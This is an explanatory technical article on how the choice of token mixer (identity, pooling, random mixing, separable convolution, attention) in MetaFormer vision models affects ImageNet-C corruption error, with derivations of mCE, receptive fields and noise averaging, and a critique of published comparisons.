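# How much the token mixer changes corruption error in MetaFormer vision models

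## The MetaFormer block and the measurement of corruption error

A MetaFormer is a neural network for images that has the layout of a Transformer with one part left unspecified. That part, the token mixer, passes information between positions in the image. It can be attention, a convolution, an average over neighbouring positions or a fixed random mixture, or it can be left out. Corrupted images are photographs with added noise, blur, fog or compression damage. How much the token mixer changes a network's error on these images depends on which parts of the network stay the same when the mixer is swapped, and on the unit used to measure the error.

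### The block and its four stages

A network of this kind first divides the image into a grid and converts each cell into a vector of C numbers, its features. Each such vector is a token. With N cells the image becomes a table X of N rows and C columns, and every block takes in a table and puts out another of the same shape. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, introduced the term MetaFormer and wrote the block as two steps:

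$$Y = \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X)) + X$$

$$Z = \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)\,W_1)\,W_2 + Y$$

Norm brings the features to a common mean and spread before each step. The first equation contains the token mixer, which lets one row of the table affect another. The second contains the channel MLP, a small two-layer network applied to each row separately, with the same weights for every row. The matrix W₁ widens each token from C to rC numbers (r is 4 in the 2021 models), the non-linear function σ keeps the two layers from collapsing into a single matrix, and W₂ brings the token back to C numbers.

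The terms "+ X" and "+ Y" are residual connections, which add each step's input to its output. The mixer therefore only has to compute a correction to the tokens. If it adds nothing, the tokens still reach the channel MLP unchanged.

Yu and colleagues tested how much each part of the block contributes by removing parts from a small 12-block model that uses pooling as its mixer. The intact model reached 77.2% clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted validation photographs in ImageNet-1K (a standard collection with 1,000 classes) for which the network's first choice is right. Accuracy fell to 0.1% without residual connections, the level of random guessing, to 5.7% without the channel MLP, and to 46.1% without normalisation. Replacing pooling with the identity, an operation that returns its input unchanged, lowered it only to 74.3%. Pooling has no weights, and the channel MLPs contain most of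 the model's parameters. With r = 4, each channel MLP has 8C² weights, which add up to about 9.4 million of the model's 11.9 million parameters over the twelve blocks.

The models arrange their blocks in four stages, and each new stage halves the height and width of the grid and widens the tokens. The layout of the small 2021 models is as follows.

| Stage | Grid for an image of H × W pixels | Tokens at 224 × 224 pixels | Channels | Blocks in a 12-block model |
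|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H/4 × W/4 | 3,136 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | H/8 × W/8 | 784 | 128 | 2 |
| 3 | H/16 × W/16 | 196 | 320 | 6 |
| 4 | H/32 × W/32 | 49 | 512 | 2 |

A 2021 model with L blocks has L/6 blocks in each of stages 1, 2 and 4 and L/2 in stage 3. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) keeps the two equations and the four grids but distributes the blocks differently across stages. It reports corruption results for its ConvFormer and CAFormer models, which have 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in the smallest size and 3, 12, 18 and 3 in the larger sizes. The last two stages hold 12 of 18 blocks or 21 of 36, so changing the mixer only in those stages still affects more than half of the blocks.

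Changing the mixer never turns communication between positions fully on or off. The convolutions that shrink the grid between stages combine neighbouring cells whichever mixer is used. The normalisation in the 2021 pooling models computes its mean and variance over all tokens together, so it also passes a little information between positions. Attention mixes channels as well as tokens, so switching to it changes slightly more than the name "token mixer" suggests.

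### A hypothesis argued from clean images

Yu and colleagues hypothesized from these models that the general block matters more for performance than the particular mixer inside it. To test this, they chose a deliberately weak mixer, average pooling. Their pooling model with 56 million parameters reached 82.1% clean accuracy, compared with 81.8% for DeiT-B, an attention model with 86 million parameters, and 81.0% for ResMLP-B24, which mixes tokens with a learned matrix and has 116 million. Models built on pooling networks also beat those built on ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, at detecting objects on the COCO dataset and labelling the regions of a scene on ADE20K.

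They added that the hypothesis does not make the token mixer insignificant, and their own experiments support this. When they replaced pooling with attention in the last two stages of the 12-block model, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.0%. Part of that rise may come from the hybrid's 4.6 million extra parameters and from its different batch size, learning rate and normalisation. Even so, the 3.8-point rise is larger than the 2.9-point gap between pooling and the identity.

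All of this evidence comes from ordinary photographs, because the team did not test the models on corrupted ones in 2021. Two mixers might extract equally good features from a sharp photograph but differ a good deal in how they spread or suppress noise, so a high score on clean images does not guarantee a matching score on corrupted ones. The hypothesis could therefore hold for clean accuracy and fail for corruption error, or the reverse.

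### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The usual test for corrupted images is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by running the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through 15 algorithms, each at five levels of severity. The algorithms fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
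- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

That makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for tuning a model before testing. Some later work combines all 19 corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws random samples of 100,000 images from them, so its figures are not directly comparable with scores over the standard 15.

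ImageNet-C measures average-case error because its algorithms corrupt images without reference to the model under test, whereas an attacker would choose noise to fool a given network. The protocol asks researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, though it allows other distortions and the usual cropping and mirroring. Synthetic corruptions might be a poor guide to real ones, but Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested this for blur. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the image site Flickr and found that results on the synthetic blurs tracked results on the real ones.

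Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Write E for the top-1 error rate (the share of images whose first-choice class is wrong), f for the network, c for the corruption and s for the severity. The corruption error is then

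$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. Researchers multiply it by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, lower is better, and a network can score above 100: SqueezeNet, a very small convolutional network, gets 104.4.

Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images. ResNet-50 has a published CE of 80 for this noise, so its average error is 80% of AlexNet's, or 70.9%. Its error on clean images is 23.9%, so the noise lowers its accuracy by 47 points. The CE doesn't measure this loss because it only compares ResNet-50 with AlexNet on noisy images.

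That comparison mixes two things, since ResNet-50 starts from a much better position: AlexNet already errs on 43.5% of clean images. For this reason Hendrycks and Dietterich define a second measure, which counts only the error that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

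The relative mCE is the average of the relative CE over the 15 corruptions. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the relative CE is (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04, or 104 on the usual scale, which matches the published table. The formula in the original paper lacks the brackets, and subtracting the clean error once instead of at each severity gives 83. Gaussian noise therefore raises ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's. The difference is larger for JPEG compression, which adds about 23 points to ResNet-50's error and only about 17 to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50 has a relative CE of 132 even though its CE is 77.

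Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general. They also found exceptions, such as DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. It makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). So architecture can change corruption error in a direction that clean accuracy does not predict, at least by a few points.

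A network that guessed at random would lose no accuracy to corruption, so its relative mCE would be a perfect zero even though its mCE would be about 129. Calculating relative mCE also requires the error on each corruption separately. The robustness table of Yu and colleagues from 2022 gives only one mCE per model, so relative mCE cannot be calculated from it. Separating the effect of the mixer from the effect of general accuracy in their models therefore requires comparing mCE at equal clean accuracy.

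### What one point of mCE is worth

Because mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's errors, one point of mCE is not equal to one point of accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports both measures for the same networks, so one can be converted to the other. Two of the networks are MLP-Mixers, which mix tokens with a learned two-layer network. The base model classifies 47.00% of ImageNet-C images correctly and has an mCE of 67.35. The large model classifies 40.47% correctly and has an mCE of 75.84. The two differ by 6.53 points of accuracy and 8.49 points of mCE, so one point of mCE corresponds to about 0.77 points of accuracy.

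AlexNet's published errors give the same figure. If a change to a network lowers its error by one point on every corruption, each CE falls by 100 divided by AlexNet's error on that corruption, which is 1.08 points for impulse noise (AlexNet error 92.3%) and 1.77 for brightness (56.5%). The average fall over the 15 corruptions is 1.29 points, so one point of average CE corresponds to 1 / 1.29 = 0.77 points of error.

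Other pairs of models in Benz and colleagues' table give similar ratios. The two Vision Transformers, which use attention, differ by 0.81 points of accuracy for each point of mCE, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ by 0.78. A four-point difference in mCE therefore corresponds to roughly three points of accuracy, or about 1,500 of the 50,000 photographs in an average corrupted version of the validation set.

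The rule is most reliable within one family of networks and can fail between families when the difference is small. ResNet-50 and the large MLP-Mixer differ by 1.30 points of ImageNet-C accuracy but only 0.86 points of mCE, a ratio of about 1.5. The reason must be that the two networks distribute their errors differently across corruption types, because a point of error on brightness or JPEG adds more to mCE than a point on noise. Swapping token mixers could also shift that distribution, so the conversion to accuracy is only a rough guide when the mCE gap is a point or less.

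*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have produced and scored ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it reports the plain average error alongside mCE. Small differences in mCE between papers are therefore less informative than small differences between models that one team has scored in the same way.

### Three test sets without corruption

Papers on robustness often report scores on three other datasets alongside mCE. Yu and colleagues (2022) reported them as top-1 accuracies, for which higher is better. ImageNet-R, from the Hendrycks team that collected the blurry photographs, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroideries and toys. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000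 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes that the team kept because ResNet-50 models misclassified them.

None of these is a corruption test, because no image in them is a damaged copy of a validation photograph. In ImageNet-C the object, pose and background stay the same while the damage varies, so any rise in error is due to the damage. An ImageNet-R image such as a cartoon of a lighthouse has no clean original, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* falls back on ordinary validation photographs of the same 200 classes as its baseline. ImageNet-A may also not be neutral between convolution and attention, because its images were chosen from the mistakes of convolutional networks, although they fool other architectures too.

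## What each token mixer does to the image grid

Token mixers differ in which tokens they combine to make each new token and in where the weights for that combination come from. The weights can come from a fixed rule, a random draw, training or the image itself. In the formulas of the next two subsections, X is the mixer's input, which is the table after normalisation.

### The basic mixers: identity, pooling and random mixing

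The identity returns its input:

$$\text{Identity}(X) = X$$

The identity mixer moves nothing between positions, and Yu and colleagues call it a token mixer only for convenience. The first half of an identity block still changes each token's scale before the channel MLP, because the residual connection adds the token to its own normalised copy. It adds no features from neighbouring tokens.

Pooling averages the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of each token and subtracts the token itself. For the token in row i and column j of the grid,

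$$\text{Pool}(X)_{i,j} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} X_{i+p,\,j+q} \;-\; X_{i,j}$$

The operation treats every channel separately. Yu and colleagues subtract the token because the residual connection adds it back afterwards. The mixer therefore outputs the difference between the local average and the token, which is zero where neighbouring tokens are equal and large where a token differs sharply from its neighbours. At the edges of the grid, the code they published with the 2021 paper averages only the cells that exist, so a corner token's average covers four cells instead of nine.

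Random mixing multiplies the table by a matrix that never changes after its first random draw:

$$\text{RandomMixing}(X) = W_R X, \qquad W_R = \text{softmax}(U)$$

U is an N × N matrix of independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The softmax exponentiates each entry and divides it by the sum of its row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. Each new token is then a weighted average of all N old tokens. The same matrix serves every image and every channel, and it ignores geometry: a token in the opposite corner gets as much weight, on average, as the token next door. (The 2022 paper prints the product as XW_R, but the dimensions only fit with the matrix on the left, as in the accompanying code.)

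The matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens. In stage 3, with 196 tokens, it has 38,416 entries. In stage 1, with 3,136 tokens, it would have 9.8 million. The 2021 experiment used random matrices in all four stages of a 12-block model, which added 21 million frozen numbers to a network with 11.9 million trainable ones. In 2022 the team used random mixing only in the last two stages, which reduced the frozen numbers in a model of the same size to 0.2 million.

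### Separable convolution and self-attention

ConvFormer uses the inverted separable convolution of MobileNetV2, an earlier convolutional network designed for phones:

$$\text{Conv}(X) = \text{Conv}_{\text{pw2}}\big(\text{Conv}_{\text{dw}}(\sigma(\text{Conv}_{\text{pw1}}(X)))\big)$$

It works in four steps:

1. The first pointwise convolution multiplies each token by a matrix that widens it from C to 2C channels (an expansion ratio of 2).
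2. The activation σ makes the result non-linear. Yu and colleagues use StarReLU, which squares positive values, sets negative ones to zero, and then applies a learned scale and offset.
3. The depthwise convolution slides a separate 7 × 7 filter over each of the 2C channels.
4. The second pointwise convolution brings each token back to C channels.

Only the depthwise step moves information between positions. It has 49 weights for each of 2C channels, or 98C weights, while the two pointwise steps together have 4C². In stage 3 of the smallest model, which has 320 channels, 93% of the mixer's weights combine channels within a token. A learned depthwise filter can average its neighbourhood, as pooling does, but it can also have negative weights and sharpen edges.

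Self-attention calculates its weights afresh for each image. In its standard form it makes three versions of every token, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the table with three trained matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V W_O, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\; K = XW_K,\; V = XW_V$$

The product of a query and a key scores how strongly one token should draw on another. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Attention uses these weights to average the values, and W_O combines the channels of the result. In practice, several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel on separate groups of channels.

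The four matrices have 4C² weights in total. For six blocks with 320 channels and two with 512, that gives 4.55 million weights, which closely matches the published increase of 4.6 million parameters when attention was added to the 2021 pooling model. Separable convolution and attention have nearly the same number of weights, so exchanging one for the other in the last two stages of the smallest 2022 model changes the total by about 0.4 million out of 26 or 27 million. Both combine channels, whereas pooling does not, so a swap between convolution and attention isolates token mixing better than a swap between pooling and attention.

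Random mixing and attention both multiply the tokens by an N × N matrix of positive weights, with each row summing to one. Random mixing draws the scores that determine these weights once, while attention computes them from the image.

| Mixer | Reach in one block | Trainable weights per block | Do the weights between positions depend on the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The token itself | None | No |
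| Pooling | 3 × 3 cells | None | No, they are equal by design |
| Random mixing | All N tokens | None (N² frozen) | No, they come from one random draw |
| Separable convolution | 7 × 7 cells | 4C² + 98C | No, they are fixed after training |
| Self-attention | All N tokens | 4C² | Yes |

The last column matters for corrupted images. Noise or fog changes a convolution's input tokens but not its filter. In attention, the same damage also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. This could help if the network gives less weight to badly damaged tokens, or hurt if the damage leads it to combine the wrong ones. The formula alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

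### Which stages use which mixer

Most of the models use one mixer throughout. RandFormer and CAFormer switch mixers between stages 2 and 3, because matrices over all pairs of tokens would require too much computation on the larger grids.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityFormer | Identity | Identity | Identity | Identity |
| RandFormer | Identity | Identity | Random | Random |
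| PoolFormer and PoolFormerV2 | Pooling | Pooling | Pooling | Pooling |
| ConvFormer | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution |
| CAFormer | Convolution | Convolution | Attention | Attention |

PoolFormer is the 2021 pooling model, and PoolFormerV2 is its 2022 revision with the newer activation and scaling. RandFormer combines identity and random mixing, so comparing it with IdentityFormer tests random mixing in 8 of the 12 blocks at the smallest size. Similarly, comparing ConvFormer with CAFormer tests attention only in the last two stages, not on the fine grids of stages 1 and 2.

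The small grids in those stages also reduce the difference between local convolution and global attention. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the stage 3 grid has 14 × 14 tokens, so a 7 × 7 filter covers a quarter of it. The stage 4 grid is 7 × 7, so the filter covers all 49 tokens when centered on the middle one, but only 16 when centered on a corner. The difference grows with image size. At 384 × 384 pixels, which Yu and colleagues also tested, the stage 3 grid has 576 tokens and the filter covers 8.5% of them, while attention still covers them all.

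### Mixing through the downsampling convolutions

A model with identity mixers still combines neighbouring parts of the image, because every stage begins with a convolution that shrinks the grid. According to sail-sg's *metaformer*, the repository with the team's code for the 2022 models, the first of these convolutions has a 7 × 7 kernel and a stride of 4 pixels. The other three have 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 2.

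The receptive field is the width of the square of pixels that can affect one token. It follows from a simple rule. If the current field is r pixels wide and neighbouring cells lie j pixels apart, an operation with a k × k kernel widens the field to

$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j$$

and a stride of 2 then doubles j. An identity block has k = 1 and adds nothing. A 3 × 3 pooling block adds 2j. For IdentityFormer and for PoolFormer-S12, the small PoolFormer with 12 blocks, the field grows as follows.

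| After | Cell spacing j (pixels) | IdentityFormer (pixels) | PoolFormer-S12 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Stage 1 blocks | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| Second convolution | 8 | 15 | 31 |
| Stage 2 blocks | 8 | 15 | 63 |
| Third convolution | 16 | 31 | 79 |
| Stage 3 blocks | 16 | 31 | 271 |
| Fourth convolution | 32 | 63 | 303 |
| Stage 4 blocks | 32 | 63 | 431 |

IdentityFormer ends with 49 tokens that each depend on a square 63 pixels wide, about 8% of the image's area. The square is the same size however many blocks the model has. Neighbouring squares overlap by 31 pixels. The network averages the 49 tokens and classifies the result, so its decision uses evidence from the whole image. Before averaging, however, it cannot relate the features of two objects at opposite ends of a photograph.

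In PoolFormer-S12, a token's receptive field is 431 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the image. This may be why Yu and colleagues found almost the same clean accuracy with 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 pooling windows. However, 431 pixels is an outer limit, and pixels near the edge of the field affect the token through far fewer paths than pixels in the middle.

The same rule gives CAFormer-S18, the smallest CAFormer, a receptive field of 247 pixels before the first attention block. Most of this comes from the three 7 × 7 convolution blocks in each of the first two stages. A token near the centre of the grid can therefore carry some information from the entire image when attention begins. Attention adds direct connections between distant tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' content.

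An experiment with a different layout shows how much accuracy depends on convolutions outside the mixer. Yu and colleagues built an isotropic IdentityFormer, which keeps the same grid resolution throughout, following the layout of DeiT-S, the small version of the attention model DeiT. In the standard DeiT layout, the first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so without a mixer, no later convolution joins them.

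| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic IdentityFormer | 22 | 68.2% |
| Isotropic IdentityFormer with a convolutional stem | 23 | 75.4% |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.8% |

The convolutional stem replaces the patch-cutting layer with four convolutions of stride 2. It raises accuracy by 7.2 points, which is 62% of the gap between the plain isotropic model and DeiT-S, even though all the blocks still use the identity as their token mixer. The paper lists only three kernel sizes, 7, 3 and 3, for the four layers. If the fourth is also 3 × 3, the stem widens each token's receptive field from 16 to 35 pixels. The stem also adds about a million parameters and some non-linear processing, so the wider receptive field may not explain the entire gain. Yu and colleagues do, however, name the receptive field of the stem and downsampling layers as an important factor.

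They also concluded that IdentityFormer's performance does not come from its hierarchical structure, meaning the four shrinking grids. The results support a weaker claim, that an identity model can work without the hierarchy. The four-stage IdentityFormer of similar size, with 21.3 million parameters, reaches 78.2%, ten points above the plain isotropic model and 2.8 above the one with the stem, so the convolutions that come with the hierarchy account for a good part of its accuracy. A small difference between two mixers therefore does not mean that mixing is unimportant, since some mixing happens in layers that both models share.

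### Mixing through normalisation

Normalisation can also pass information between tokens. Plain Layer Normalization computes the mean and spread of each token's channels separately, so it passes nothing from one position to another. In the 2021 code for the pooling models, Modified Layer Normalization computes a single mean and spread over all channels, rows and columns together, so each token can affect the others.

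The 2022 models do not all use the same version of layer normalisation. According to a comment in an adapted copy of the code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, IdentityFormer, RandFormer and PoolFormerV2 use Modified Layer Normalization, while ConvFormer and CAFormer use plain Layer Normalization. The copy was adapted outside the team, so it is weaker evidence than the team's own release, but the comment agrees with the 2021 code on pooling. If the comment is right, this route does not affect the comparison between ConvFormer and CAFormer, but comparing either of them with a basic-mixer model changes the normalisation as well as the mixer.

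Modified Layer Normalization shares little information across the grid. Each application shares only two numbers, whereas attention can send a different vector to every token, and a 12-block model applies the normalization 24 times inside its blocks. Strictly speaking, those two numbers depend on every pixel, so IdentityFormer's 63-pixel receptive field describes only the path through the convolutions.

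The two shared statistics can still matter for a damaged image. Suppose noise affects half of a photograph and increases the overall variance of the features by 50%. Modified Layer Normalization then shrinks every token, including those in the undamaged half, to 1/√1.5, or about 0.82, of the size it would have without the noise. With plain Layer Normalization, the noise wouldn't change how the undamaged tokens are scaled. But the modified version preserves the relative sizes of tokens, whereas the plain version brings every token to the same spread. On clean images, replacing the modified version with the plain one lowered PoolFormer-S12's accuracy by 0.7 points. That experiment doesn't show whether the shared statistics or the preserved sizes explain the difference.

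### How random mixing averages noise

Averaging reduces random noise, so it is tempting to rank the mixers by how strongly they average. Random mixing looks excellent on this measure. Its weights for one token are

$$w_n = \frac{e^{u_n}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{u_k}}, \qquad 0 \le u_n < 1$$

Because e^u lies between 1 and e, the largest weight in a row is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the smallest. With 196 tokens, the average weight is 1/196, and individual weights lie between about 0.58 and 1.58 times that average. Random mixing is therefore close to an ordinary average over the whole grid.

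If every token carries independent noise with the same variance v, a weighted average has noise variance v multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. For a large number of tokens,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{E[e^{2u}]}{(E[e^{u}])^2} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{(e^2-1)/2}{(e-1)^2} \approx \frac{1.08}{N}$$

where E is the average over the random draw. In stage 3 the variance falls to 1.08/196 of its original value, or 0.55%, compared with 0.51% for an exact average. In stage 4, with 49 tokens, it falls to about 2.2%.

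The useful differences between positions shrink just as much. Any two output tokens have different random weights, but if the input tokens are independent with a mean of zero, the outputs have a correlation of about 0.92 (1/1.08), so every position receives nearly the same summary of the image.

The residual connection then adds each original token, including its noise, to that summary. If normalisation left the scale unchanged, the noise variance would become 1 + 2/196 + 1.08/196, or about 1.016 times its original value. Each token therefore leaves the block with slightly more noise than it had on entry, even though the mixer's output is almost free of noise. Later layers can use the clean summary, but they have to learn to do so.

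### Why a 3 × 3 average does not predict corruption error

Pooling averages nine tokens with equal weights and then subtracts the central token. This gives the central token a weight of −8/9 and each of its eight neighbours a weight of 1/9, so the mixer's output contains 64/81 + 8/81 = 8/9 of the variance of independent noise. The average alone would contain 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9. Any smoothing appears only when the residual connection adds the central token back.

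How much then appears depends on the scale of the mixer's output. Write X now for the tokens before normalisation and Avg(X) for their 3 × 3 average. Modified Layer Normalization subtracts one mean from the whole grid, which cancels in the pooling formula, and divides by one spread s. The first half of a PoolFormer block then becomes, for each channel,

$$Y = (1-a)\,X + a\,\text{Avg}(X), \qquad a = \frac{\lambda\gamma}{s}$$

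Here γ is the trained weight of the normalisation, and λ is a second trained factor, LayerScale, that multiplies the mixer's output. Away from the borders, the block changes the variance of independent noise by the factor

$$\left(1-\frac{8a}{9}\right)^2 + 8\left(\frac{a}{9}\right)^2 = 1 - \frac{16a}{9} + \frac{8a^2}{9}$$

With a = 1 this gives the expected 1/9. With a = 0.5 it gives 1/3, with a = 0.1 it gives 0.83, and with a = 2 it gives 1, so there is no reduction. Above 2 the block amplifies noise. In PoolFormer-S12, λ starts at 0.00001, so the untrained blocks hardly smooth anything. Training then sets the final strength separately for each channel in each block.

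Noise also lowers the strength a, because it increases the measured spread s. If noise doubles the variance of the features, a drops from 1 to 0.71, and the remaining noise rises from 11% to 19% of its original variance. The calculation for a clean image therefore overestimates how much the block smooths a noisy one, even though the trained weights are the same.

The next normalisation rescales whatever remains after averaging, so the channel MLP responds to the ratio of useful signal to noise, not to the noise level alone. Averaging can lower that ratio. If a fine pattern alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, any 3 × 3 window has five cells of one sign and four of the other, so the average has a size of 1/9 and the pattern keeps only 1/81 of its variance. Independent noise keeps 1/9 of its variance, so the ratio of signal variance to noise variance falls to a ninth of its original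 value. In a broad patch of uniform colour, averaging raises the ratio because it preserves the colour and removes most of the noise.

The assumption of independence fails early in the network as well. The first convolution uses 7 × 7 squares spaced 4 pixels apart, so neighbouring tokens share a strip 3 pixels wide and therefore some of their noise. Successive averages also overlap, so two 3 × 3 averages in a row reduce independent noise to about 1/18 of its variance, instead of the 1/81 expected if the noise were still independent after the first average.

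The amount of noise that convolution and attention pass on varies with their weights. For a depthwise filter, it depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/49 when the filter averages 49 values equally and can exceed 1 when it sharpens. For attention over 196 tokens, if the weights are held constant, the sum ranges from 1/196, when a token draws equally on all tokens, including itself, to 1, when it draws on a single token.

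Only three of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise. Averaging does not change a uniform shift in the features, such as one that a change in brightness might cause. Blur averages neighbouring pixels before the network receives the image, and averaging again cannot restore the lost detail.

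## What the published comparisons hold fixed

A difference in mCE between two networks measures the effect of the token mixer only if the networks match in everything else. The early comparisons of attention and convolution on ImageNet-C used finished networks that also differed in layout, size, training data and training recipe (the augmentation, optimiser, schedule and regularisation).

### Comparisons of finished networks, 2021 to 2023

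Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested twenty pre-trained models: four convolutional networks, fourteen vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers. They highlighted DeiT-Tiny, an attention model with 5 million parameters, which had an mCE of 60.08, compared with 65.54 for ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters. DeiT-Tiny was also less accurate on clean images (71.9% against 76.0%), so clean accuracy cannot explain its lower mCE. They concluded that vision transformers are inherently more robust to corruption than ResNet-50 and the MLP-Mixers.

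Unlike the usual mCE, theirs covers only severities 2 and 5 and is not divided by AlexNet's errors. The printed formula subtracts one error rate from the other, and the text describes a sum, but the published values must be averages, because AlexNet itself scores 83.18 and its two error rates would add up to about 166. One point in this table is therefore one percentage point of error, or about 1.3 points of ordinary mCE.

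The design can't support the word "inherently". In the same table, ViT-Base scores 58.55 and DeiT-Base 42.30, although both have the same architecture and 86 million parameters. That 16-point gap is three times the gap between DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-50. Training probably accounts for much of it, but the test set-up may account for some. Benz and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 81.4% for the base ViT and 76.5% for the base MLP-Mixer, whereas Morrison's team measured 75.7% and 72.5%. On ResNet-50, the two teams agree to within about 0.1 points. Different weights, or a different scaling of the input pixels for some models, could produce this pattern.

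The comparison by Benz and colleagues uses the standard mCE, but its models differ in training data as well as architecture. The two ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, while the ordinary ResNet-50 was trained only on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1K. A fairer pair in the same table is ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on a very large set of images with hashtags. Their clean accuracies are almost equal (81.4% and 81.2%), and the ViT's mCE is 8.5 points lower (51.98 against 60.49). But the extra training images alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 16.2 points, from 76.70 to 60.49.

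The team also had a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K, with a clean accuracy of 76.7%. It matches the ordinary ResNet-50 in training data and nearly matches it in accuracy, but they left it out of the ImageNet-C table. Benz and colleagues warn that with publicly available models it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture.

A third set of figures comes from Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *CycleMLP*. Their network mixes tokens with a fully connected layer that reads different channels from slightly shifted positions. Their ImageNet-C table also includes ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, so three papers rank the same two architectures:

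| Paper | ResNet-50 | MLP-Mixer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | 65.54 | 65.54 (base), 69.65 (large) | Average error at severities 2 and 5 |
| Benz and colleagues | 76.70 | 67.35 (base), 75.84 (large) | Standard mCE |
| Chen and colleagues | 76.7 | 78.8 (size not given) | Standard mCE |

The base Mixer has the same corruption error as ResNet-50 to two decimals in one paper, and an error more than nine points lower in another. In the third, an MLP-Mixer's error is two points higher than ResNet-50's. The exact match could be a coincidence or a copying error. The fifteen corruption errors in the row that reports 78.8 do average 78.8, so that figure is not an arithmetic mistake. Model size could explain part of the difference, since the large Mixer does much worse than the base one, but even the large Mixer's 75.84 is about three points below 78.8.

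Another row in the *CycleMLP* table is probably mislabelled. It lists an mCE of 62.0 for Swin-S, the small version of Swin, a four-stage network that computes attention inside windows. Yu and colleagues list 62.0 for the tiny version, Swin-T, and 52.7 for Swin-S. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 61.96 for Swin-T and 54.92 for Swin-S. The row's fifteen entries average 61.97, which almost exactly matches the Swin-T figures.

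The label matters for the paper's claim that CycleMLP is more robust than Swin. CycleMLP-S, with 50 million parameters, has an mCE of 53.7. That is 8.3 points better than the disputed row, but 1.0 worse than one of the Swin-S figures in the other two papers and 1.2 better than the other.

Those two papers' results also differ by 2.2 points on Swin-S, but by no more than 0.1 on Swin-T and the larger Swin-B. Results from different papers can therefore differ by two points for nominally the same network.

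Tian and colleagues found that attention models of equal clean accuracy do not have similar mCE, which suggests that attention itself does not set the level of corruption error. In this table, PVTv1 is an early four-stage attention network and PVTv2 is its successor.

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 72.14% | 71.13 |
| PVTv1-T | 75.00% | 79.56 |
| PVTv2-B1 | 78.70% | 62.65 |
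| DeiT-S | 79.83% | 54.60 |
| PVTv1-S | 79.79% | 66.89 |
| PVTv2-B2 | 82.02% | 52.56 |
| DeiT-B | 81.80% | 48.52 |
| PVTv1-L | 81.72% | 59.86 |
| PVTv2-B5 | 83.77% | 45.90 |

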